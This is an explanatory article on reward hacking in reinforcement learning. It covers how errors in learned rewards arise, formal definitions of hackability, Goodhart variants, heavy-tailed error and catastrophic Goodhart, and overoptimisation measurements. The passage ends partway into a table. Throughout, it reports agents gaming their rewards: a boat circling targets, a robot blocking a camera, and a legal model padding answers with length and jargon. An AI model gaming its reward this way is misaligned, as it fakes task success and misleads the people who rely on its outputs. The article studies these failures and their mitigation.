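# Reward hacking and noise in learned rewards: how errors in a reward signal are exploited, measured and reduced

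## Learned rewards and the two meanings of "reward hacking"

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which an agent raises its training score by exploiting errors in the score instead of doing the task the score is meant to measure. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that follows its actions. For simple tasks, a programmer can write the reward as a rule, but for many others, such as giving a helpful answer or producing a faithful picture, nobody has a formula. Developers then train a second model to supply the reward, or run an automatic check, and every such substitute makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes only slow the agent's learning, but others reward the wrong behaviour every time it occurs, and an agent that searches for reward will tend to find them.

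### How an agent learns from reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. A policy may be deterministic (always heat below 70°F) or stochastic (heat with some probability). The return adds up the rewards of a whole episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

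G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return over all the episodes it might produce. Training is a search for a policy with a high J.

Policy gradient methods conduct this search by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, the policy's parameters change by the return times the gradient of the action's log-probability, so actions with high returns become more likely. Suppose the room is at 67°F. One step of heating raises it to 69°F and gives a reward of 1, while a step without heating lets it fall to 65°F and gives a reward of 0. The policy starts with a probability p = 0.5 of heating, and a single parameter θ sets p through the logistic function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.5 for heating and −p = −0.5 for not heating. A step with heating raises θ by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 (times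 a learning rate), and a step without it leaves θ unchanged. On average θ rises by 0.25 per step, so the thermostat becomes more likely to heat.

The average update is right, but individual updates scatter around it. Subtracting a baseline, here the expected reward of 0.5, removes the scatter. Heating now moves θ by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and not heating moves it by (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage. Random reward errors that average to zero add the same kind of scatter without changing the average update.

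Training a language model is a simpler problem in one respect. As Lambert sets it out, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and one reward usually covers the entire answer, with no discounting. Two algorithms dominate in this setting, and they differ mainly in the baseline:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return still to come, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also clips its objective: once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set ratio, pushing further in the same direction brings no gain.
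- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes the advantage of each one as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the successful answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Because the mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group, one wrong reward changes the advantage of every answer in it.

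### Where learned rewards come from

Preference models are the best-known kind. People, or an AI model in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns scores that reproduce these choices. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores with choices. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

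P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88 percent. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction, so the zero point of a preference model's score is arbitrary, and anyone who wants to compare the score with another measure must first put both on a common scale.

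The similarity between an image and a sentence can serve as a reward for agents that take images as input. Models trained on captioned images convert both into vectors in the same space, and similarity is measured by how close the vectors are. An agent told to open a red door gets a higher reward the better its camera image matches that instruction.

Some reward models are classifiers that are trained alongside the agent. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves a small window across a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit. A classifier predicts the digit from what the window has uncovered, and its confidence in the correct label determines the reward. Early in training the classifier is inaccurate, which makes the reward unreliable.

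Automatic checkers run unit tests on a generated program or compare the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution. Programmers write many of these checkers by hand, so "learned" applies only loosely, but they belong here because they also make errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker of final answers gives a correct answer the same reward whether it came from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a fabricated derivation.

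A reward model can steer behaviour even when it isn't used to train the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n produces more good answers, but also more that the reward model overrates.

Training, by contrast, moves the policy away from its starting point, towards answers on which the reward model may have had little data. Developers commonly restrain this movement with a penalty. With π₀ for the starting policy, the training objective becomes

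maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

and both averages run over answers y that the trained policy π writes. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved. It is zero while the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence on that prompt is log 100, or about 4.6. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its origin, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward.

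### True reward, proxy reward and the boat race

The true reward measures performance on the intended task, while the proxy reward is the score the agent trains on. Experimenters rarely have the full true reward, so in most studies they replace it with a measure more trustworthy than the proxy, either an exact check or a "gold" reward model that the agent never trains on.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case of an agent earning a high score without achieving the intended goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly,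 timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The reward in this case was the game's own points, not the output of a learned model. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given on the way to a goal. Here they changed the best policy from racing to circling. A shaping reward cannot change the best policy if it is potential-based, meaning that each state has a fixed value and the agent receives the change in value from one state to the next. Ignoring discounting, a loop that ends where it began then earns no net shaping reward.

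Learned rewards fail in a similar way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. The paper also describes how the proxy and true reward often rise together early in training, and then, in a stage called overoptimisation, the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

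### When a proxy is safe to optimise

It would be convenient to have a proxy that an agent could optimise as hard as it liked. Skalse and colleagues asked whether such proxies exist and gave the first formal definition of what they would have to satisfy. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J(π) < J(π′) on the proxy, but J(π) > J(π′) on the true reward.

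If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true reward is half as large. Small differences in value can also matter. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is still unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom gets more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 versus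 1) but less true reward (2.5 versus 3).

These proxies are safe only if the robot acts deterministically. If it can act at random some of the time, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can give a worse policy a higher return. A policy of always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

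The main theorem generalizes this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving all policies the same expected return. No useful simplification of the true reward is therefore unhackable over that set. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case where one reward is constant.)

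The proof is short for policies that can remember the past. If the two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, chosen at random at the start of each episode, can reach any return in between as λ varies. Any other policy π therefore has the same proxy return as the mixture with some λ = α, and the same true return as the mixture with some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the ranking of policies is the same under both rewards. The proof for policies without memory is harder but uses a similar linearity, because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action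 in each state.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

It is less clear how much this should worry anyone who trains on a learned reward. The theorem concerns what could happen somewhere in the space of policies, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. Their definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would make the dish-washing reward hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a good definition has to specify what counts as a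 reasonable proxy and how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but, in one of its results, applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The question is then whether the optimal policy scores higher than the reference policy on the learned reward but lower on the true reward.

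Experimental work mostly uses "reward hacking" to mean that a model has exploited a flawed reward, rather than that it could. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the term when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score high on the proxy while performance on the true objective gets worse.

### A second usage, and two gaps

In the literature on noisy rewards, "reward hacking" can mean nearly the opposite of its usual sense. Li and colleagues use the term for an experiment in which they replace the unfinished classifier with one from a model that has already converged, so the policy trains on a nearly clean reward from the first step. The experimenters change the reward themselves, without any exploitation by the agent. A training curve labelled "with reward hacking" in their plots therefore shows the favourable condition, where a reader would normally expect the failure.

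Each usage has its own measure. The proxy-true gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, on a common scale, at one point in one training run. Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" with the opposite sign. The oracle gap is the difference in task performance between a run trained on the learned reward and a matching run trained on a near-perfect one.

Suppose that halfway through training, a reward model gives an agent's answers an average score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an exact check gives them 0.6. The proxy-true gap is 0.3. If a matching run trained on the exact check has reached 0.8 by then, the oracle gap is 0.2. If the reward model's errors instead canceled on average, its average score would also be 0.6 and the proxy-true gap would be zero. The oracle gap could still be 0.2, because the noise had slowed the agent's learning. So a reward can do harm even when the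 proxy-true gap is zero, and the oracle gap alone doesn't show whether an agent is exploiting its reward or just learning slowly.

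## Which reward errors an agent can exploit

An agent can exploit an error in its reward only if the error recurs. If a reward model overrates an answer only once, the agent gains nothing lasting by repeating it, but if the model overrates the answer every time, the agent can learn to give that answer and keep collecting the excess reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They write that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, but that a corrupted reward is harder to handle because its average may be wrong.

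Most real rewards contain both kinds of error. Write V for the true reward of an answer and U for its proxy reward. Then

U = V + b + ε

where b is the average error over many scorings of the same answer, and ε is whatever remains, different each time and zero on average. The first is fixed error and the second is redrawn noise.

### Redrawn noise costs samples

If b is zero for every answer, the expected proxy return of any policy π equals its expected true return, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

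E[U] = E[V + ε] = E[V] + 0.

The ranking of policies is therefore the same under both rewards, and so is the average policy-gradient update.

Noise increases the number of samples the agent needs. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and each scoring adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. After n scorings of each answer, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). Reducing this error to 0.05, half the true difference, takes 800 scorings of each answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, 200 are enough.

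GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which noise increases. In a large group where a quarter of the answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.43 to 1.09, shrinking the average advantages by a factor of about 2.5. Better answers still get higher advantages on average, but prompts with noisy scores affect training less than prompts with clean ones.

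All this requires the noise to average to zero for each answer separately. If a reward model overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount, its errors average to zero over the whole dataset, but it still favors longer answers. Random flips of a pass-or-fail reward also violate the condition, because they can only lower the reward for a true pass and raise it for a true fail, so the average error depends on the true result.

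### Fixed error gives the agent something to find

A reward model with frozen weights normally returns the same number for the same text, so its error on a given answer is fixed. For example, a right response might have a true reward of 1 and a wrong response a true reward of 0, with a fixed error added to each, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The wrong response outranks the right one if its error is larger by more than 1. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2, so this happens with probability 1 − Φ(1/√2), or 24 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

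The agent usually has more than one wrong response to choose from. With ten, at least one outranks the right response in 68 percent of cases. (If each had an independent 24 percent chance of outranking it, the figure would be 94 percent, but all ten compete with the same right response, and if the error in that response's reward happens to be high, it beats most of them at once.) With a hundred wrong responses, the figure is 92 percent. An agent that searches well can therefore find more errors to exploit in a larger space of possible behaviour, even if the reward model is no less accurate on a typical response.

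If the error were drawn anew each time a response was scored, the agent could average it out. Scoring each response ten times would cut the chance of a wrong ranking from 24 percent to about 1.3 percent, and scoring it a hundred times would make that chance negligible. Averaging doesn't reduce a fixed error, because the response gets the same score every time. When a fixed error ranks the wrong response higher, further training only makes the policy more likely to produce it.

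A language model seldom writes exactly the same answer twice, but it can repeat habits, such as writing at length or citing sources. It can exploit a fixed error in a reward model when the error is tied to such a habit, because the error then carries over to new prompts. If the errors instead varied haphazardly from one answer to the next, high and low errors would cancel across many new prompts, and the language model would learn little from them.

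*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a recent example from legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scorings, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many clustered at the length limit. Citations and legal jargon, both nearly absent before training, also increased. None of these changes earned any true reward, so the policy had apparently learned to raise its proxy reward without improving its legal reasoning.

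### How much of a proxy gain is real

Even an error unrelated to the true reward makes the highest-scoring answer look better than it is. An answer usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the error raises its score. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, we can calculate exactly how much each contributes.

Let the true reward V and the error e be independent and normally distributed, with U = V + e. Now write V as kU + W, choosing k so that the remainder W is uncorrelated with U. Because e is independent of V, the covariance of V and U is just Var(V), which gives

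k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so knowing U reveals nothing about W. Each point of proxy reward above the average therefore brings k points of expected true reward:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula to explain part of the gap between a proxy and a gold reward model. They also show that the formula holds approximately for errors that aren't normally distributed, as long as the errors stay within narrow bounds.

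In best-of-100 selection where the true reward and the error each have a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has a proxy gain of about 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is a gain in true reward, and the rest is error.

A noisier proxy increases the proxy gain but reduces the true gain. If the error variance rises from 1 to 4, the proxy gain of best-of-100 increases to 5.61, but the true gain falls to 1.12, a fifth of the proxy gain. Anyone who judges the method by its proxy score would therefore prefer the worse reward model.

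The formula also applies to noise that is redrawn each time an answer is scored, provided that selection uses a single scoring of each answer. Averaging ten scorings per answer cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.1, and best-of-100 selection then yields a true gain of 2.39 out of a proxy gain of 2.63. If the error is fixed, repeated scoring does not reduce it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest version of the problem to beat, by using Bayes' rule. If the variances are known, one can correct the overestimate by multiplying each score's distance from the average by k, the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances. This improves the reward estimates, but it can change which answer ranks first only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, with an average of zero and a true variance of 1, a score of 3 with error variance 1 predicts a true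 reward of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 predicts 2.

In this model, k stays above zero however large the error variance is, so more selection always increases true reward, though by less than it increases the proxy reward. The model therefore never predicts overoptimisation, in which true reward falls as selection increases. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in their experiments and concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or something other than selection for noise was causing the fall.

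### Four types of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. Gao and colleagues apply the same scheme to reward models.

- **Regressional Goodhart** is the effect in the formula above. Selecting on an inexact measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, because every inexact measure parts from its goal at the top of the range.
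- **Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure was accurate. The measure may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases in which longer answers are better. It learns to favour length, and goes on doing so where extra length no longer helps.
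- **Causal Goodhart** arises when someone acts on the measure without acting on what made it informative. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality. Padding an answer raises the length and the proxy reward but adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest case is a teacher who alters the grades instead of teaching.
- **Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own goals. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models too weak for deliberate manipulation of the reward model, and warned that their results might not extend to models that were capable of it.

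The types overlap. Padding an answer can be causal Goodhart at first and extremal Goodhart once the answer is longer than any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional type in their data, and attributed most of the decline in true reward to extremal Goodhart. This attribution is an interpretation of the curves, since their experiments didn't isolate the four effects. But it fits the account by Wang and colleagues, in which the evaluator breaks down on kinds of output that were rare in its training data.

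### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

Independent normal error cannot cause a decline by itself. One possible cause is error with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An answer's enormous score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from exceptional quality.

A crude example shows how this reverses the effect of selection. Suppose the true reward is again normal with variance 1, and 999 answers in 1,000 have no error, but the remaining one has a random error between 100 and 1,000 points, unrelated to its true reward. The table compares best-of-n selection under this reward and under one with normal error of variance 1.

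| n | Proxy gain, normal error | True gain, normal error | True gain, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 0 |

When the reward is used to pick the best of up to 100 answers, the one with rare errors is better because it is usually exact. With 1,000 answers, the sample has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one grossly overrated answer, in which case an overrated answer is selected. With 10,000 this is practically certain, and the selected answer is no better on average than one chosen at random. A test on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss the problem.

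El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze how the tail of a proxy's error distribution affects its correlation with the true reward among the top-scoring candidates. They estimate with a rough formula that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 and normally distributed error stays usefully correlated until selection keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law, so that extreme values become rarer only slowly, problems can begin when selection keeps fewer than 14 percent of candidates. The correlation at the top can even become negative if the power-law error has a thicker tail than the true reward.

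The exponential distribution lies between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine an exponential error with a true reward that is uniform between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward rises and then levels off. This happens because an exponential error is memoryless, meaning that when it exceeds a given level, the excess has the same distribution whatever that level is. Past a certain threshold, a higher proxy score therefore gives no more information about the true reward.

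If the error in a reward signal is independent of the true reward, selecting answers by their score can't push the average true reward below its starting level, however heavy the error's tail. For any given error, the answer with the higher true reward still has the higher score, so the error can at most cancel the gains from selection. Selection can lower the average true reward only if the error depends on the true reward or on something correlated with it.

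Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to dependent errors. If true reward and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the share of a proxy gain that is real becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this share equals k. The share is negative only if c is below −a, which is possible only if the error has a larger variance than the true reward. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward has the larger variance, so in their analysis the share is never negative and optimisation always helps.

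Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. The true reward starts with an average of 1 and can't go below 0. Strong selection for high proxy scores drives it towards 0, and faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the error's density falls with the cube of its size, selecting proxy scores above 100 leaves an average true reward of about 0.0001. If it falls with the fourth power, the average is about 0.000001, because an error of a given size then goes with an even smaller true reward. Tail thickness alone is therefore a poor guide when the error depends on the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sums up earlier work by calling relative tail thickness the main factor, but notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

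A decline doesn't require exotic distributions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The starting policy produces them with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score that favours the third response. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. The proxy still has a correlation of 0.82 with true acceptability under the starting policy, because that policy rarely produces the worst response.

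Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each of the policy's starting probabilities by e^(U/β) and rescales them to sum to 1. At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.45 and the average acceptability is 0.74. With β = 0.1, both improve, to 0.53 and 0.82, mainly because the policy shifts from the second response to the first, and the proxy is right about the difference between these two common responses. Optimising harder against the same reward model, with β = 0.02, raises the proxy reward to 0.63 but lowers acceptability to 0.47, because the policy now gives the rare third response, which the proxy gets wrong, 86 percent of the time.

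### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to stop a policy before it reaches such responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether it can. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws qualify, but normal and exponential distributions don't.

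Their central result is that if the starting policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some other policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above it to c/t. These scores are all larger than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is approximately

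(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

where P(U > t) is the probability under the starting policy. In a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the aim is to add 10 points to the average score, and the starting policy exceeds a score of x with probability 1/x³. Making scores above 1,000 occur 1 percent of the time requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the starting policy. Making scores above 100,000 occur 0.01 percent of the time raises the average by at least as much and requires a divergence of only about 0.002. If the probability is e^(−x) instead, both options need a divergence of about 10, so choosing rarer and more extreme answers no longer reduces the divergence required.

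Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence from the starting policy can only slightly change the average of a quantity that has a light tail under that policy. So when the true reward has a light tail and the error a heavy one, the proxy reward can grow without limit at near-zero divergence while the true reward stays near its starting value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The policy behaves as before on nearly every prompt but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high proxy reward.

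Kwa and colleagues' positive result requires the error to be light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy under the penalty then grows without limit as β approaches zero. They find a similar contrast for an agent that picks at random among answers above a threshold, so the effect isn't limited to KL divergence.

The negative result proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many policies could score well under a KL penalty and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. A policy that has used up its budget can raise the proxy reward further by giving up some quality on ordinary answers to make its rare exploits more extreme, especially when those exploits already earn very large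 rewards.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more abstract setting. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present level of performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A developer cannot use either theorem to work out how limited the agent must be for a given reward model.

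### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two real reward models for heavy tails, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. In one test, they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. In another, they used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on text from Llama. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but another statistical test was consistent with a light one. Starling's result on Llama's text is more relevant than its result on random text, because a policy in training starts out writing like a chat model.

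Sampling gives little information about the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also ran a search that alters tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was very unlikely to write it (log-probability −1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain about 0.02 in average reward. (The paper prints 0.026, but its figures multiply to 0.019.) Best-of-n selection from about 1.7 million answers has the same KL divergence and should gain far more. The search found an exploit, but its reward was too small and its probability too low to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

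This is moderately reassuring about two models. The tests measured the tail of the proxy reward rather than the error itself, so a light-tailed error is plausible but not certain. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Other sources of reward could behave differently. Financial returns, for example, are known to have heavy tails.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, overoptimisation shouldn't occur, yet Gao and colleagues found it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, since answers with very high errors may have features that people dislike. They don't rule out that a stronger search would find heavy tails, or that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier experiments had them. Dependence is consistent with Gao and colleagues' own explanation, because if a reward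 model fails on unfamiliar text, its errors depend on the kind of text.

One of their examples shows that light-tailed error can be exploited even when it averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is standard normal. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. Answers with proxy scores above 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74. With a threshold of 3, the average falls to about 0.34, because most answers that score so highly are mediocre ones with a large positive error. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for very high thresholds. The correct limit is 1, the top of the noisy band, but the average true reward still can't grow without bound.) A reward model may therefore be right on average about good, middling and bad answers alike and still mislead an agent, because its errors vary more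 for one group than another.

### What an agent can't learn from its own reward

Everitt and colleagues show why an agent, however clever it is, cannot notice and discount errors in its reward without further information. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment.

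"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The argument pairs each environment with a mirror image, where a state's true reward is 1 − R instead of R and a different corruption makes the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it acts the same way in both. Its average true rewards per step in the two add up to 1, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other.

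Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its sensor. The rewards the robot observes fit a wrong shower reading and a wrong cake reading equally well, so it has no better reason to trust the reward for baking cakes than the reward for standing in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues next make milder assumptions: they limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent move freely between states, and make high true rewards common. They consider an ordinary agent, which maximises the observed reward, and a Bayesian agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. In some environments, both still lose nearly as much as possible, because each eventually settles on the state that looks best to it, and that state may be corrupt. With ten states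 whose rewards might be corrupt, the long-run loss is 0.9 per step out of a maximum reward of 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the reward signal there is too high, the agent gets no evidence of the error. Decoupled feedback, as Everitt and colleagues call it, helps by letting the agent also learn about a state's reward from outside that state. This information might come from watching an expert, from stories about what people value, or from an occasional careful evaluation by a human supervisor.

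Consider two states, at most one of which is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can observe the rewards of both states from either one, and gets 0 and 1 each time. Both states would have to be corrupt for either value to be wrong, so the agent can conclude that both values are right.

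In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the greatest number of places that may be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right value because at most q observations are false and all the others agree, so five places are enough if two may be corrupt.

The vote depends on errors being tied to the place of observation, as with a faulty sensor. It does not correct a bias that the evaluators share. If every evaluator prefers a confident answer to a correct one, five of them will agree on the wrong value. Everitt and colleagues note that irrational experts and mistaken evaluations probably need other assumptions. Both kinds of error are to be expected when a reward model learns from human preferences.

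## Measuring the gap over a training run

A training log shows that the proxy reward is rising, but not whether the true reward is too. To compare the two, researchers have to score the policy at many points in training with both the proxy and something closer to the truth. Using human judgements for this would be very expensive, because it takes a great many to detect small effects. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. Later work has corrected and extended their results, but much of it still uses the same design.

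### A gold model in place of human judges

The stand-in, which they called the gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Whatever score it gave an answer counted as the true reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score.
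3. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of the labels and kept the rest for validation.
4. They optimised a policy, in most runs one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n selection or PPO, and recorded both scores along the way.

To put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted win probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible on validation pairs.

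They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes d behave like a distance. For example, moving the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by m gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so doubling the move quadruples the divergence but doubles d. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives a divergence of 10.0 and a d of 3.2.

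One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as n grew.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
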